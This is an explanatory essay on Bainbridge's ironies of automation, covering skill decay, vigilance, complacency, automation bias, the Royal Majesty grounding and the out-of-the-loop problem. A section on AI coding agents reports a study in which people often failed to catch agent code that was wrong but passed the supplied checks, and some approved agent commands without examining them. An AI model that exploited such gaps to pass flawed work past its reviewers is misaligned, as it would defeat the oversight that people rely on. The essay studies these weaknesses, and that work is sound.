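# Ironies of automation and the erosion of the human fallback

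## Bainbridge's 1983 argument and the terms it needs

Automation gives machines work that people used to do, but most automated systems still keep some people to watch the machine and do its work when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the routine work the machine takes away is also the work that kept people able to stand in for it. Her cases came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Later writers have applied the idea to ships, cars, financial trading and cloud computing.

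An operator in a refinery runs a distillation column by hand, using a row of valves and a row of gauges. When the feed gets colder, she knows that the temperature in the column will fall in a few minutes, so she opens the steam valve before it does. Then the company installs automatic controllers, which read the same temperatures and move the same valves many times a minute. The operator stays, but now she sets the targets, watches the controllers hold them, and steps in if they don't.

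Engineers call this *supervisory control*, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment control and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. The operator has become the plant's *human fallback*, who must detect a failure of the automation and do its work herself. A *takeover* is the change from automatic to human control while the plant is running. She may plan one, for instance to manage the column during a difficult change of feed, or she may have to take over because the automation has failed.

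*Degree of automation* means how much of a task the machine does. A controller that moves a valve automates more than a program that recommends a valve setting and waits for the operator to agree. Researchers now usually rank degree of automation by stage (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and by level within each stage, from slight help to full control. The vocabulary of the early 1980s was looser, and Bainbridge wrote mostly of modes of operation. For example, a plant might run and shut down automatically while people still handled start-up and anything abnormal.

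Three years before Bainbridge's paper, Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) distinguished automating control from automating monitoring. A machine that takes over control leaves the pilot to monitor it, whereas an alarm automates monitoring by checking on the pilot. Designers can increase either without the other, so an aircraft flown entirely by hand may still have extensive automated monitoring.

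Bainbridge worked in the psychology department of University College London. She had learned her trade in the early 1960s in an Oxford group that studied operators on the job; at one paper mill she followed an operator round and noted down everything he did and all the information he had. Her doctorate, finished in 1972, dealt with people who controlled the power supply to steel-making furnaces. By the time of the ironies paper, screens with computer-generated displays were arriving in control rooms alongside panels of directly wired instruments. Some companies made operators write readings in a log to force them to keep looking. (It didn't work very well, she remarked, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.)

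Barry Strauch's 2017 retrospective, which reuses the title *Ironies of Automation*, links the timing of Bainbridge's paper to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators named operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be taken out of such systems altogether.

Bainbridge opened by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". An irony therefore requires someone whose expectation was wrong. In her paper that is the designer, who tries to remove an unreliable operator and ends up depending more on that operator. The paradox is that automating a process leaves the operator with a task that only someone in continuous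 control of the process could do.

### The argument

Bainbridge did not number her premises. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary remainder.
2. The remainder consists of monitoring the automation and taking over from it.
3. People are bad at monitoring for rare events.
4. Someone who is not in control of a process lacks current knowledge of it.
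5. Manual and diagnostic skills need use.
6. Takeovers come when the process is abnormal, so they demand more skill than average.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Some of these claims could be overturned by an experiment or a survey, and others follow from the way companies set up the job. The first is partly each kind. People must do whatever machines don't, and no evidence could show otherwise. But Bainbridge also held that the remaining tasks are *arbitrary*, because the operator gets whatever the designer could not think how to automate, and perhaps nobody has asked whether those tasks make a sensible job or what support they require. That is an empirical claim about designers, and she offered little evidence for it. She made a related claim that designers' mistakes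 cause many operating problems, and noted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

The second premise is mostly conceptual. If a machine does the controlling and a person answers for the machine's failures, that person has to notice the failures and deal with them. Bainbridge argued that having a low-paid, unskilled watcher call an expert when something looks wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the expert can't take over either without regularly reviewing their knowledge and practising their skills. The premise leaves out much of what people do in plants. The engineers Bainbridge quoted at the start of the paper listed adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement as well as supervision, and those jobs may preserve some knowledge of the process.

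### Monitoring

Bainbridge had two separate arguments against relying on a human monitor, and only one of them is about attention.

Bainbridge based her argument about attention on vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. She cited them for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her phrase "humanly impossible" is stronger than necessary, because the argument holds if people miss rare faults much more often than the designer assumed. In that case, an automatic alarm has to watch for faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working.

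The other argument applies even to an operator whose attention never lapses. If engineers can fully specify the decisions that a process needs, a computer can make them faster than a person, weigh more variables and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at a "meta-level" whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator's judgement over the computer's. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

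That conclusion does not follow for many plants. An operator who could never calculate the valve settings can still see that a tank is about to overflow, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. The argument is strongest where good and bad control look the same until late. Bainbridge knew that an automatic controller can cause this, because it counteracts any drift in the variable it controls and so can camouflage a fault. If a pipe springs a small leak, the controller opens the valve a little further and the flow stays on target. The operator watching the flow sees no change until the valve is wide open and the controller can no longer compensate.

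### Current knowledge and skill

Bainbridge's fourth premise is that controllers keep in their heads a set of predictions and decisions already worked out from the readings, such as that a vessel will be full in ten minutes or that a pump can wait, rather than a list of the readings themselves. She called this working storage and said that it takes time to build. Part of her evidence was that operators of manual plants customarily came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have this time to prepare and must act on very little information.

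This is an empirical premise, and her own literature review shows that it doesn't always hold. She described a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots flying on autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. In emergencies with the aircraft itself, pilots on autopilot reported more planning, because the autopilot had freed them to think. Handing over control can therefore leave a person with less knowledge of one thing but more time to think about another, and which effect is larger seems to depend on where the trouble is.

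Skill differs from current knowledge. A veteran operator back from a month's holiday has most of her skill but none of the current knowledge, which she may regain from the instruments in half an hour. She could not regain a lost skill that quickly.

Bainbridge's argument about manual skill relied on studies of a simple task, moving the output of a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few actions and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. She argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how big a correction to make and when to make it, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". An expert acts on what she knows the process will do, but an operator who is out of practice has to wait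 and see what each correction has done. If the reading then looks odd, she can't easily tell whether the plant is at fault or she misjudged her last move, and every extra correction adds to her workload.

The studies compared novices with experts but did not follow experts who had stopped practising, and Bainbridge cited no evidence for the deterioration itself. Her inference is plausible, but how fast a process operator's skill fades, and which parts fade first, were open questions in 1983.

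Bainbridge argued that automation weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems for two reasons. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often (she invited readers to think of a subject they had once passed an exam in). They also acquire this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, so they mostly don't retain classroom theory without practice. The second problem affects even operators who have never worked by hand. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. If that concern was right, an automated plant's early record makes it look better than it would without those operators. An operator who was thirty when the controllers arrived might still be in the control room thirty years later, and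 only after she retired would the plant depend wholly on people who had never done her old job.

Operators seem to have felt the loss themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Operators who have kept their skill know that they can take over if necessary. Bainbridge thought that monitoring without this skill was one of the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring and very responsible but gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires.

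### Why the demand rises as the practice falls

The sixth premise is almost a matter of logic. A forced takeover happens because the automation has failed or reached its limits. The machine has already handled everything it could, so the easy situations don't reach the operator. Bainbridge hedged the inference, writing that "one can argue" that the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average at that moment.

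The hedge is justified because operators also take over deliberately when nothing is wrong, or in response to false alarms. A controller can also lose power while the process is stable, so that the operator only has to hold a valve steady. How much harder the typical takeover is than typical manual running is an empirical question, and the answer could differ a lot between a refinery and an aircraft.

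Operators of a plant that raises alarms all day get plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process, at no extra cost. They get almost none if the plant fails only once in several years, and those rare failures are no easier to handle. A company that still wants a working human fallback therefore has to pay for the practice that the plant no longer provides.

Let *f* be the number of times a year that the automation fails, and *p* the probability that the human fallback misses or mishandles a failure. The plant then has *f* × *p* unrecovered failures a year. Bainbridge's premises imply that *p* tends to rise as *f* falls, but not that the product rises. Suppose an early controller fails 50 times a year and its well-practised operators mishandle 2% of the failures, which makes one unrecovered failure a year. A better controller fails once a year and its unpractised operators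 mishandle half of the failures, which makes one unrecovered failure every two years. Unrecovered failures have halved even though the operators are 25 times as likely to mishandle a failure. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, any controller that fails less than once a year would have fewer unrecovered failures than the early one, even with no human fallback.

The error is in the designer's expectation. If she assumed that operators would go on mishandling only 2% of failures, she planned for one unrecovered failure every fifty years but will get one every two years. Had she known, she might have spent money on training, chosen a different design, or not relied on people to handle that failure.

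Bainbridge would have approved of the last option in some cases. Her argument concerns failures that leave people time to act. For failures that are over in a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted reliable automatic protection whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For slower failures she suggested remedies such as regular hands-on control and simulator practice.

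### Wiener and Curry, and the Fitts list

Researchers were already discussing much of this before 1983. Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, began their 1980 paper by remarking that everyone in the field repeated the same two statements: that the human operator would become a monitor and standby controller, and that humans are not very good monitors. They accepted both statements but questioned the hope that automation could eliminate human error in the cockpit.

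They also had better evidence on skill than Bainbridge offered, though it was anecdotal. They wrote that investigators had not yet blamed any accident on a loss of flying proficiency due to automation, but that people who trained pilots had noticed such a loss. Copilots on wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots were rusty when they gained enough seniority to become captains on older, simpler aircraft. A training manager told them that good first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they moved to the Boeing 707, and that his airline had doubled their allotted en-route training time. Many crew members regularly switched the autopilot off to maintain their skills.

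Wiener and Curry made fewer assertions than Bainbridge and mostly asked questions, such as whether a person detects failures better as a monitor or as an active controller, whether there is a "warmup" delay on taking over, and how quickly manual skills deteriorate. They suspected that equipment of *intermediate* reliability might be the most insidious. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect faults and get good at handling them, and very reliable equipment gives operators little to detect. Equipment in between seems highly reliable and then fails. Bainbridge instead put the greatest need for training at the most reliable end. Both views can be right, since theirs concerns how often failures surprise operators and hers concerns how badly prepared operators are when that happens.

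Both papers rejected the method that designers then used to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues had surveyed what "men can do better than present-day machines, and vice versa", as *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* quotes them. Designers used the resulting 11 statements, known as the "Fitts list", to give each task to whichever side was better at it. Bainbridge's criticism, which she credited to Wiener and Curry and to the engineer William Rouse, was that this method takes no account of how people and computers work together, or of how to maintain the operator's skills and motivation. Her criticism would apply even to an up-to-date list, unlike the common criticism that the list is outdated. The method treats human ability as a fixed quantity that the designer can look up, whereas on her fifth premise ability depends on the allocation,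 so people who are slightly worse than a machine at a task will be much worse at it ten years after the machine takes it over.

Bainbridge objected in particular to the list's entry on graceful degradation, which counts it as a human advantage that people's performance worsens gradually instead of collapsing. She thought this was a flaw in a machine that someone has to monitor, and that automatic systems should fail obviously.

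De Winter and Dodou (2014), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, report that despite the criticism, the list was still the most widely used technique of its kind, though the survey of practice they rely on dates from 1997. They argue that the list has lasted because it does well on the criteria philosophers of science use to appraise theories, such as plausibility and explanatory adequacy. A designer can also apply it in an afternoon, which would be hard to do with Bainbridge's alternative.

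### The verdict decades later

Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged in 2017 that the ironies were still unresolved and that Bainbridge's paper had, if anything, grown in importance. He counted 1,800 scholarly works that cited it by November 2016, against 564 for Wiener and Curry. He also doubted that anyone could resolve the ironies soon. Developers cannot promise a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human in reserve, who will still have the problems that Bainbridge described. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, had reached much the same view from case studies in three domains. They found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable, but admitted that they could not tell from published cases how widespread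 the problems were.

Bainbridge cited no accidents, but Strauch later supplied some, including several he had helped investigate. The one that best fits Bainbridge's argument happened on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*. The captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence alarms, and handed the watch to the second mate. He saw the ship making turns he couldn't explain, took manual control, and set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. Strauch saw this as almost exactly what Bainbridge had predicted, an operator taking over and setting the process into oscillation.

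The resemblance supports some of her premises more than others. The mate did not know what settings his superiors had chosen, which fits the fourth premise, a lack of current knowledge. Strauch did not claim that the mate's steering skills had decayed through disuse. In another of his cases, the 1994 crash of a turboprop at Columbus, Ohio, the captain had previously failed flight examinations and habitually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The automation had hidden a weakness he already had. This is a different problem from skill decay, and Strauch rightly listed it as a new irony.

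Strauch presented Bainbridge as building on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer known for sorting operators' behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based kinds. Bainbridge has disputed this, saying she spent much of her career pointing out what Rasmussen's models lacked, above all an account of how a person builds up an overview of a changing situation. The ironies paper warns that unused skills decline, but she says another of its key issues is that someone who has just taken over lacks this overview.

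Accidents chosen because they fit Bainbridge's mechanism can show that it is possible but not how often it operates, because nobody wrote reports on the takeovers that went well. Strauch's own figures also suggest that overall safety has improved. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, but when he wrote, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. This is compatible with Bainbridge's premises because, by the arithmetic of *f* and *p*, the accident rate can fall even if the human fallback has become much worse. Finding out whether it has requires measuring operators' performance directly, starting with how well they monitor.

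## Watching a system that rarely fails

Suppose a pressure controller in the refinery sticks at three in the morning and nobody notices until five. The operator may have watched the right gauge for hours and failed to see it move. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. She may instead have been busy with other work and not looked at the gauge, because the controller had never stuck before. This is *complacency* if she checked it less often than its real failure rate and the consequences of a miss justify. Or a diagnostic program may have reported no fault, and she trusted it over a gauge she could see. This is *automation bias*, which covers both missing what an automated aid fails to flag and following its advice when the advice is wrong.

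People often use these terms interchangeably, but the problems they describe need different remedies. A rest break might help a tired operator pay attention again, but it would do nothing for one who believes the program.

### Vigilance

Bainbridge took her claim about half an hour from Norman Mackworth's experiments, which involved no automation. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Mackworth had volunteers sit alone for two hours and watch a blank clock face with a single pointer that stepped forward once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each later half-hour.

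Most of the loss came early, and after two hours people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals, a much milder result than "humanly impossible" suggests. But the test had twelve signals in half an hour, while a plant's controllers might fail once a year. Later experiments generally found that people miss a larger share of signals as the signals become rarer, though nobody can run a laboratory watch with one signal a year. For real plants, the claim is therefore an extrapolation from that trend.

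Manual control only partly protects against missing odd behaviour. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice it in the variables they look at to control the process, but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other variables.

The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the vigilance decrement is largely "iatrogenic", like an illness caused by a doctor's treatment. Experimenters and the designers of real monitoring jobs make people watch displays that mean nothing to them, at a pace they can't alter, with little feedback and no permission to stop. Hancock attributes much of the resulting drop in performance to the task, although people usually describe it as a human weakness.

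Defenders of the older view reply that watching is hard work. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that people who do vigilance tasks rate them as demanding and stressful, which suggests that they use up some limited capacity rather than merely letting their attention wander. A better display would reduce the demand, but somebody would still have to stay ready for a rare signal that might come at any moment.

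Hancock's objection weakens Bainbridge's argument less than it may seem to. If he is right, her third premise should say that people are bad at monitoring in jobs that give them little else to do, but automation tends to create such jobs. The fault would still lie with the designer, as she argued. But a remedy would be more feasible, because an employer can redesign a job.

### Complacency

Most operators have other work to do besides watching one gauge. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people three tasks in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. Forty people took part in two experiments, over four half-hour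 sessions.

The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some people, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with about four-fifths for people with alternating reliability.

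When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. Tired attention therefore can't explain the result, because Mackworth's volunteers got worse with nothing else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found a deficit that appeared when other work competed for attention, and people seem to have saved effort on the task that looked as if it was taking care of itself. (Competing work may not always be necessary. Radiologists who use software to mark suspicious areas on a scan show related errors, and reading the scan is their only task.)

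Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Automation bias

Many automated systems give people instructions but leave the action to them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, compared people with and without such an aid. She published the experiment in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

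Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid, and Skitka had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always correct.

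Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (*omission errors*), while students without it missed 0.18. (Her text gives the aided students 65% accuracy on these events, but the mean works out to 59%.) Students with the aid also made an average of 3.92 out of six possible *commission errors*, in which they followed its wrong instructions against the evidence of the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them made all six, and only one student made none.

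Yet the aid improved the total score. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. A company that cared only about the average would be right to install the aid.

The total also shows that the students added little as monitors. An aid connected directly to the buttons would have scored 88 out of 100. Students corrected between five and six of the twelve events that the aid got wrong, but they missed about five of the 88 that it got right, for a net gain of less than one event in a hundred. They were undergraduates with a few minutes' training and little at stake, so the figure won't carry over to an airline crew. It does show that a person can correct about half of a machine's errors and still barely improve the overall result, because they also introduce errors of their own.

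The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. A person can believe that a machine fails one time in five and still rely on it to do the watching.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students. Half of the crews had a second person, who shared the monitoring. Some crews were told they must verify all of the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each directive. None of these measures made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Teaching students explicitly about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omissions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions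 cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means eliminate, since students who had learned about the errors still followed, on average, more than two of six wrong directives.

Adding a second person is a common response to the worry that one person will miss failures. If two people each missed 40% of failures independently, together they would miss 16%. In Skitka's experiment with crews, the second person did not measurably improve detection, presumably because both people relied on the same aid or on each other.

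### When it makes sense not to check

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers who inferred complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all at once. Even if she divides her attention as well as possible, she will check a reliable machine only occasionally and will sometimes miss a failure. To show that she was complacent, an experimenter has to work out how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often than that.

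Suppose a controller fails silently once in 1,000 hours on average, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed spoils $1,000 of product. A check costs $2 of the operator's time and always reveals a failure. If the operator checks every *T* hours, checking costs 2/*T* dollars an hour. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so failures cost (1/1,000) × 1,000 × *T*/2, or *T*/2, dollars an hour. The total cost, 2/*T* + *T*/2, is lowest when the operator checks every two hours.

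More generally, if a check costs *c*, the machine fails λ times an hour and an unnoticed failure costs *d* an hour, the best interval is about √(2*c*/λ*d*). With checks still at $2, it comes out like this:

| Average time between failures | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Best interval between checks | Average time a failure goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | $1,000 an hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
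| 100,000 hours | $1,000 an hour | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 100,000 hours | $100,000 an hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |

A controller that is a hundred times more reliable should be checked a tenth as often. When it does fail, the failure goes unnoticed for ten hours instead of one. The operator isn't complacent, because checking more often would have cost more than it saved, but an investigator who saw only the ten hours would probably say she was. Checking every 20 hours would be complacent in a plant like the one in the last row, where it would cost about $10 an hour instead of $2.

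Moray and Inagaki are right about the logic, but the operator needs to know the failure rate, and she learns very little about it by watching a reliable machine. A controller that fails every 1,000 hours on average still has a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a fault. That is well over a year of her shifts, after which she might reasonably think the controller far more reliable than it is. Each check also takes effort on her part, while most of the harm from a missed failure usually falls on someone else. The best interval between checks may therefore be longer for her than for the company.

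In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, the constant and alternating routines were equally reliable when averaged over the whole design, so the failure rate alone can't explain the gap in detection. One could still argue that a machine whose performance keeps changing deserves more attention. The objection is weaker against Skitka's experiment. Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six critical events and followed the target no worse than those with it, so watching the gauges can't have interfered much with tracking.

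Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin answered the objection more directly by measuring how much people checked. They gave participants a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system and recorded which readings each participant opened before accepting a diagnosis. Participants commonly opened too few to verify it.

People also sometimes check too much. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

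### Judging a machine that decides better

Bainbridge's other argument about monitoring is that a person has no good basis for overruling a machine that makes better decisions. This applies however often the person checks. Suppose a machine's yes-or-no decisions are wrong once in 1,000 times, the operator's own judgement is wrong once in 50, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree about 21 times, and the operator will be right in only about one of those cases. Unless leaving a wrong decision in place does more than about 20 times as much harm as overruling a right one, the operator should never intervene.

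The calculation changes if she checks the result of the decision instead of making the decision again. Suppose she checks only whether the tank is overflowing, and gets that wrong once in 10,000 checks. When her check contradicts the machine, she is now right about ten times out of eleven.

The argument fails where the result is easier to check than to produce and appears while there is still time to act. It holds much better for decisions whose results arrive late or never. A doctor who doubts a program's estimate of a patient's risk over the next five years has no such result to check. She can only compare the estimate with her own, so the first calculation applies again.

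Bainbridge considered making the computer's decisions easier to follow. If a person must monitor the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can understand, at a speed they can follow, even where this is less efficient. The company then loses some of the benefit it bought the computer for. She also considered showing the correct values on a screen beside the actual ones. But a computer that can generate the correct values can also compare them with the actual ones and raise the alarm, and an operator who expects no failure won't watch the screen.

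A check also has to be independent of what it checks. A ship's officer can't calculate a position from satellite signals in her head, but she can compare the water's depth with the chart or take a position from a different instrument. In 1995 the officers of a cruise ship had several such checks available for a day and a half.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within an hour, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its compass heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for about a second and showed the small letters "DR" on its display. The autopilot kept steering by these positions as if they came from satellites.

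Over the next 33 hours, wind and current carried the ship sideways at about half a mile an hour. On the evening of 10 June it ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 1997. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so each plot repeated the error. A second receiver on the bridge used Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land. It was working and would have shown the drift. The officers needed it to detect the GPS failure, but they regarded it as a backup to consult only after they knew GPS had failed.

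The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and would have sounded an alarm if the two had diverged. After the cable failed, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched.

On the last evening the chief officer looked for the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy from the plotted course, and took it for the buoy, but it was a different one many miles from the entrance. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He also held his course when lookouts reported lights that should not have been visible from the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead.

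A vigilance decrement explains little of this, because the officers changed watch every few hours and had regular work to do. Complacency explains why they plotted the ship's position every hour without comparing GPS with Loran-C. The comparison would have taken a minute or so, and with 1,509 people on board it was worth making at any plausible failure rate. Automation bias fits the chief officer's mistake, since he relied on the position on the chart to identify the radar target. The false report about the second buoy is harder to blame on automation, because an officer could also lie to the master on a ship without it. Still, an officer who trusted the plotted position might have thought the lie harmless.

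The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment as a probable cause, along with poor training and the design of the bridge system. The design deserves a large share of the blame, because Bainbridge had already called for automatic systems that fail obviously, and this one signaled its failure with a one-second chirp and two small letters.

### Checking the work of AI agents

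Software developers now supervise AI coding agents, programs that take a goal in ordinary language, edit files, run tests and return finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail and a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The experimenters had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

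People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the person rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the compulsory checks, for example by reading the code, trying an example or questioning the agent. In 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was right. In another five, people tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there. One task involved a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example could not reveal this fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

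This resembles the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty*, which would also have come out the same whether or not anything was wrong. The formula for the best interval counts checks as if each one could reveal the failure. In 35 cases the programmers did run a test or find something that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise the evidence.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that looking for longer would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

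Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth more effort, which may have been a sensible judgement about a laboratory exercise. But low stakes can't explain why people who handed over faulty code were highly confident.

Reviewing finished code also differs from approving an agent's actions one at a time, as users of many coding tools do before the agent runs a command. Dissanayake and colleagues' only evidence about such approvals comes from interviews with 12 regular AI users. Some described approving commands without examining them, and one said that a long exchange could consist mostly of answers like "yes" and "no". These interviews show that the habit exists, but they can't establish how many harmful actions people let through.

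The experiment also favored participants in one respect, because four of every six tasks contained a defect, which gave anyone who noticed good reason to be suspicious. After the first three tasks, the experimenters showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure seems to have had a similar but brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. A developer whose agent goes wrong once in a hundred tasks would usually see dozens of correct tasks between failures.

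## Losing track of what the automation is doing

At five in the morning, an alarm alerts a refinery operator that the pressure controller has stuck. She is awake, has run this column for twenty years, and takes over at once. But she doesn't know that the controller had been closing a valve for an hour before it stuck, or that a vessel downstream is nearly full. She would probably know both if she had been moving the valve herself.

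The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people intervene more slowly or less well because they were not in active control just before. Skill decay takes months or years of disuse, but an operator can fall out of the loop in a single shift without losing any skill. She recovers once she understands what the plant is doing, if there is time to work that out.

### What a controller keeps in mind

This operator lacks the working storage that Bainbridge described, the up-to-date picture of the process that manual operators came in early to build. They could build it while a colleague was still running the plant, but someone who takes over after a failure usually faces a process that is already changing. Bainbridge thought an operator could still shut a plant down by hand if it was safe to leave the process alone for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening.

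Bainbridge's description suggests why an operator who has monitored a plant for hours might know less about its state than someone who arrived half an hour ago. Operators predict what the plant will do partly to prepare for their own next actions. An operator who expects to open a valve in ten minutes has to work out what the level will be by then, but she doesn't have to if she expects the controller to open it. A conscientious monitor could make the same prediction anyway, and experiments are needed to show whether people do.

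Most of those experiments use a broader term, *situation awareness*, which means knowing the current state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, defined these as three levels in 1988. She also devised a way to measure them, in which the experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as what the pressure is, whether it is too high for this stage of the process, and whether the vessel will need venting in the next five minutes.

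The operator also has to know what the automation is doing. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 as a possible example. The crew may have set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees. One knob set either value, depending on the mode the crew had selected. At approach speed, the aircraft descended about four times as fast as they apparently intended. Pilots who mistake the mode can know the weather, the route and the aircraft's height and still be wrong about what will happen next.

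### Controlling and watching

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) compared people who controlled a system with people who only watched it. Their earlier paper, *The Internal Model*, appears to cover the same experiment and describes the method in more detail.

Eighteen students tried to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a screen. In the manual condition the student steered the cursor with a joystick, and in the automatic condition a simulated autopilot steered it while he watched. About five times in each 150-second trial, the cursor abruptly began to respond differently to the controls, so that whoever was steering had to anticipate much further ahead. The student squeezed a trigger when he noticed the change. If he hadn't noticed within six seconds, the cursor gradually went back to normal.

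The experiment lasted six days. One group controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and the remaining group monitored throughout. The students who controlled detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored.

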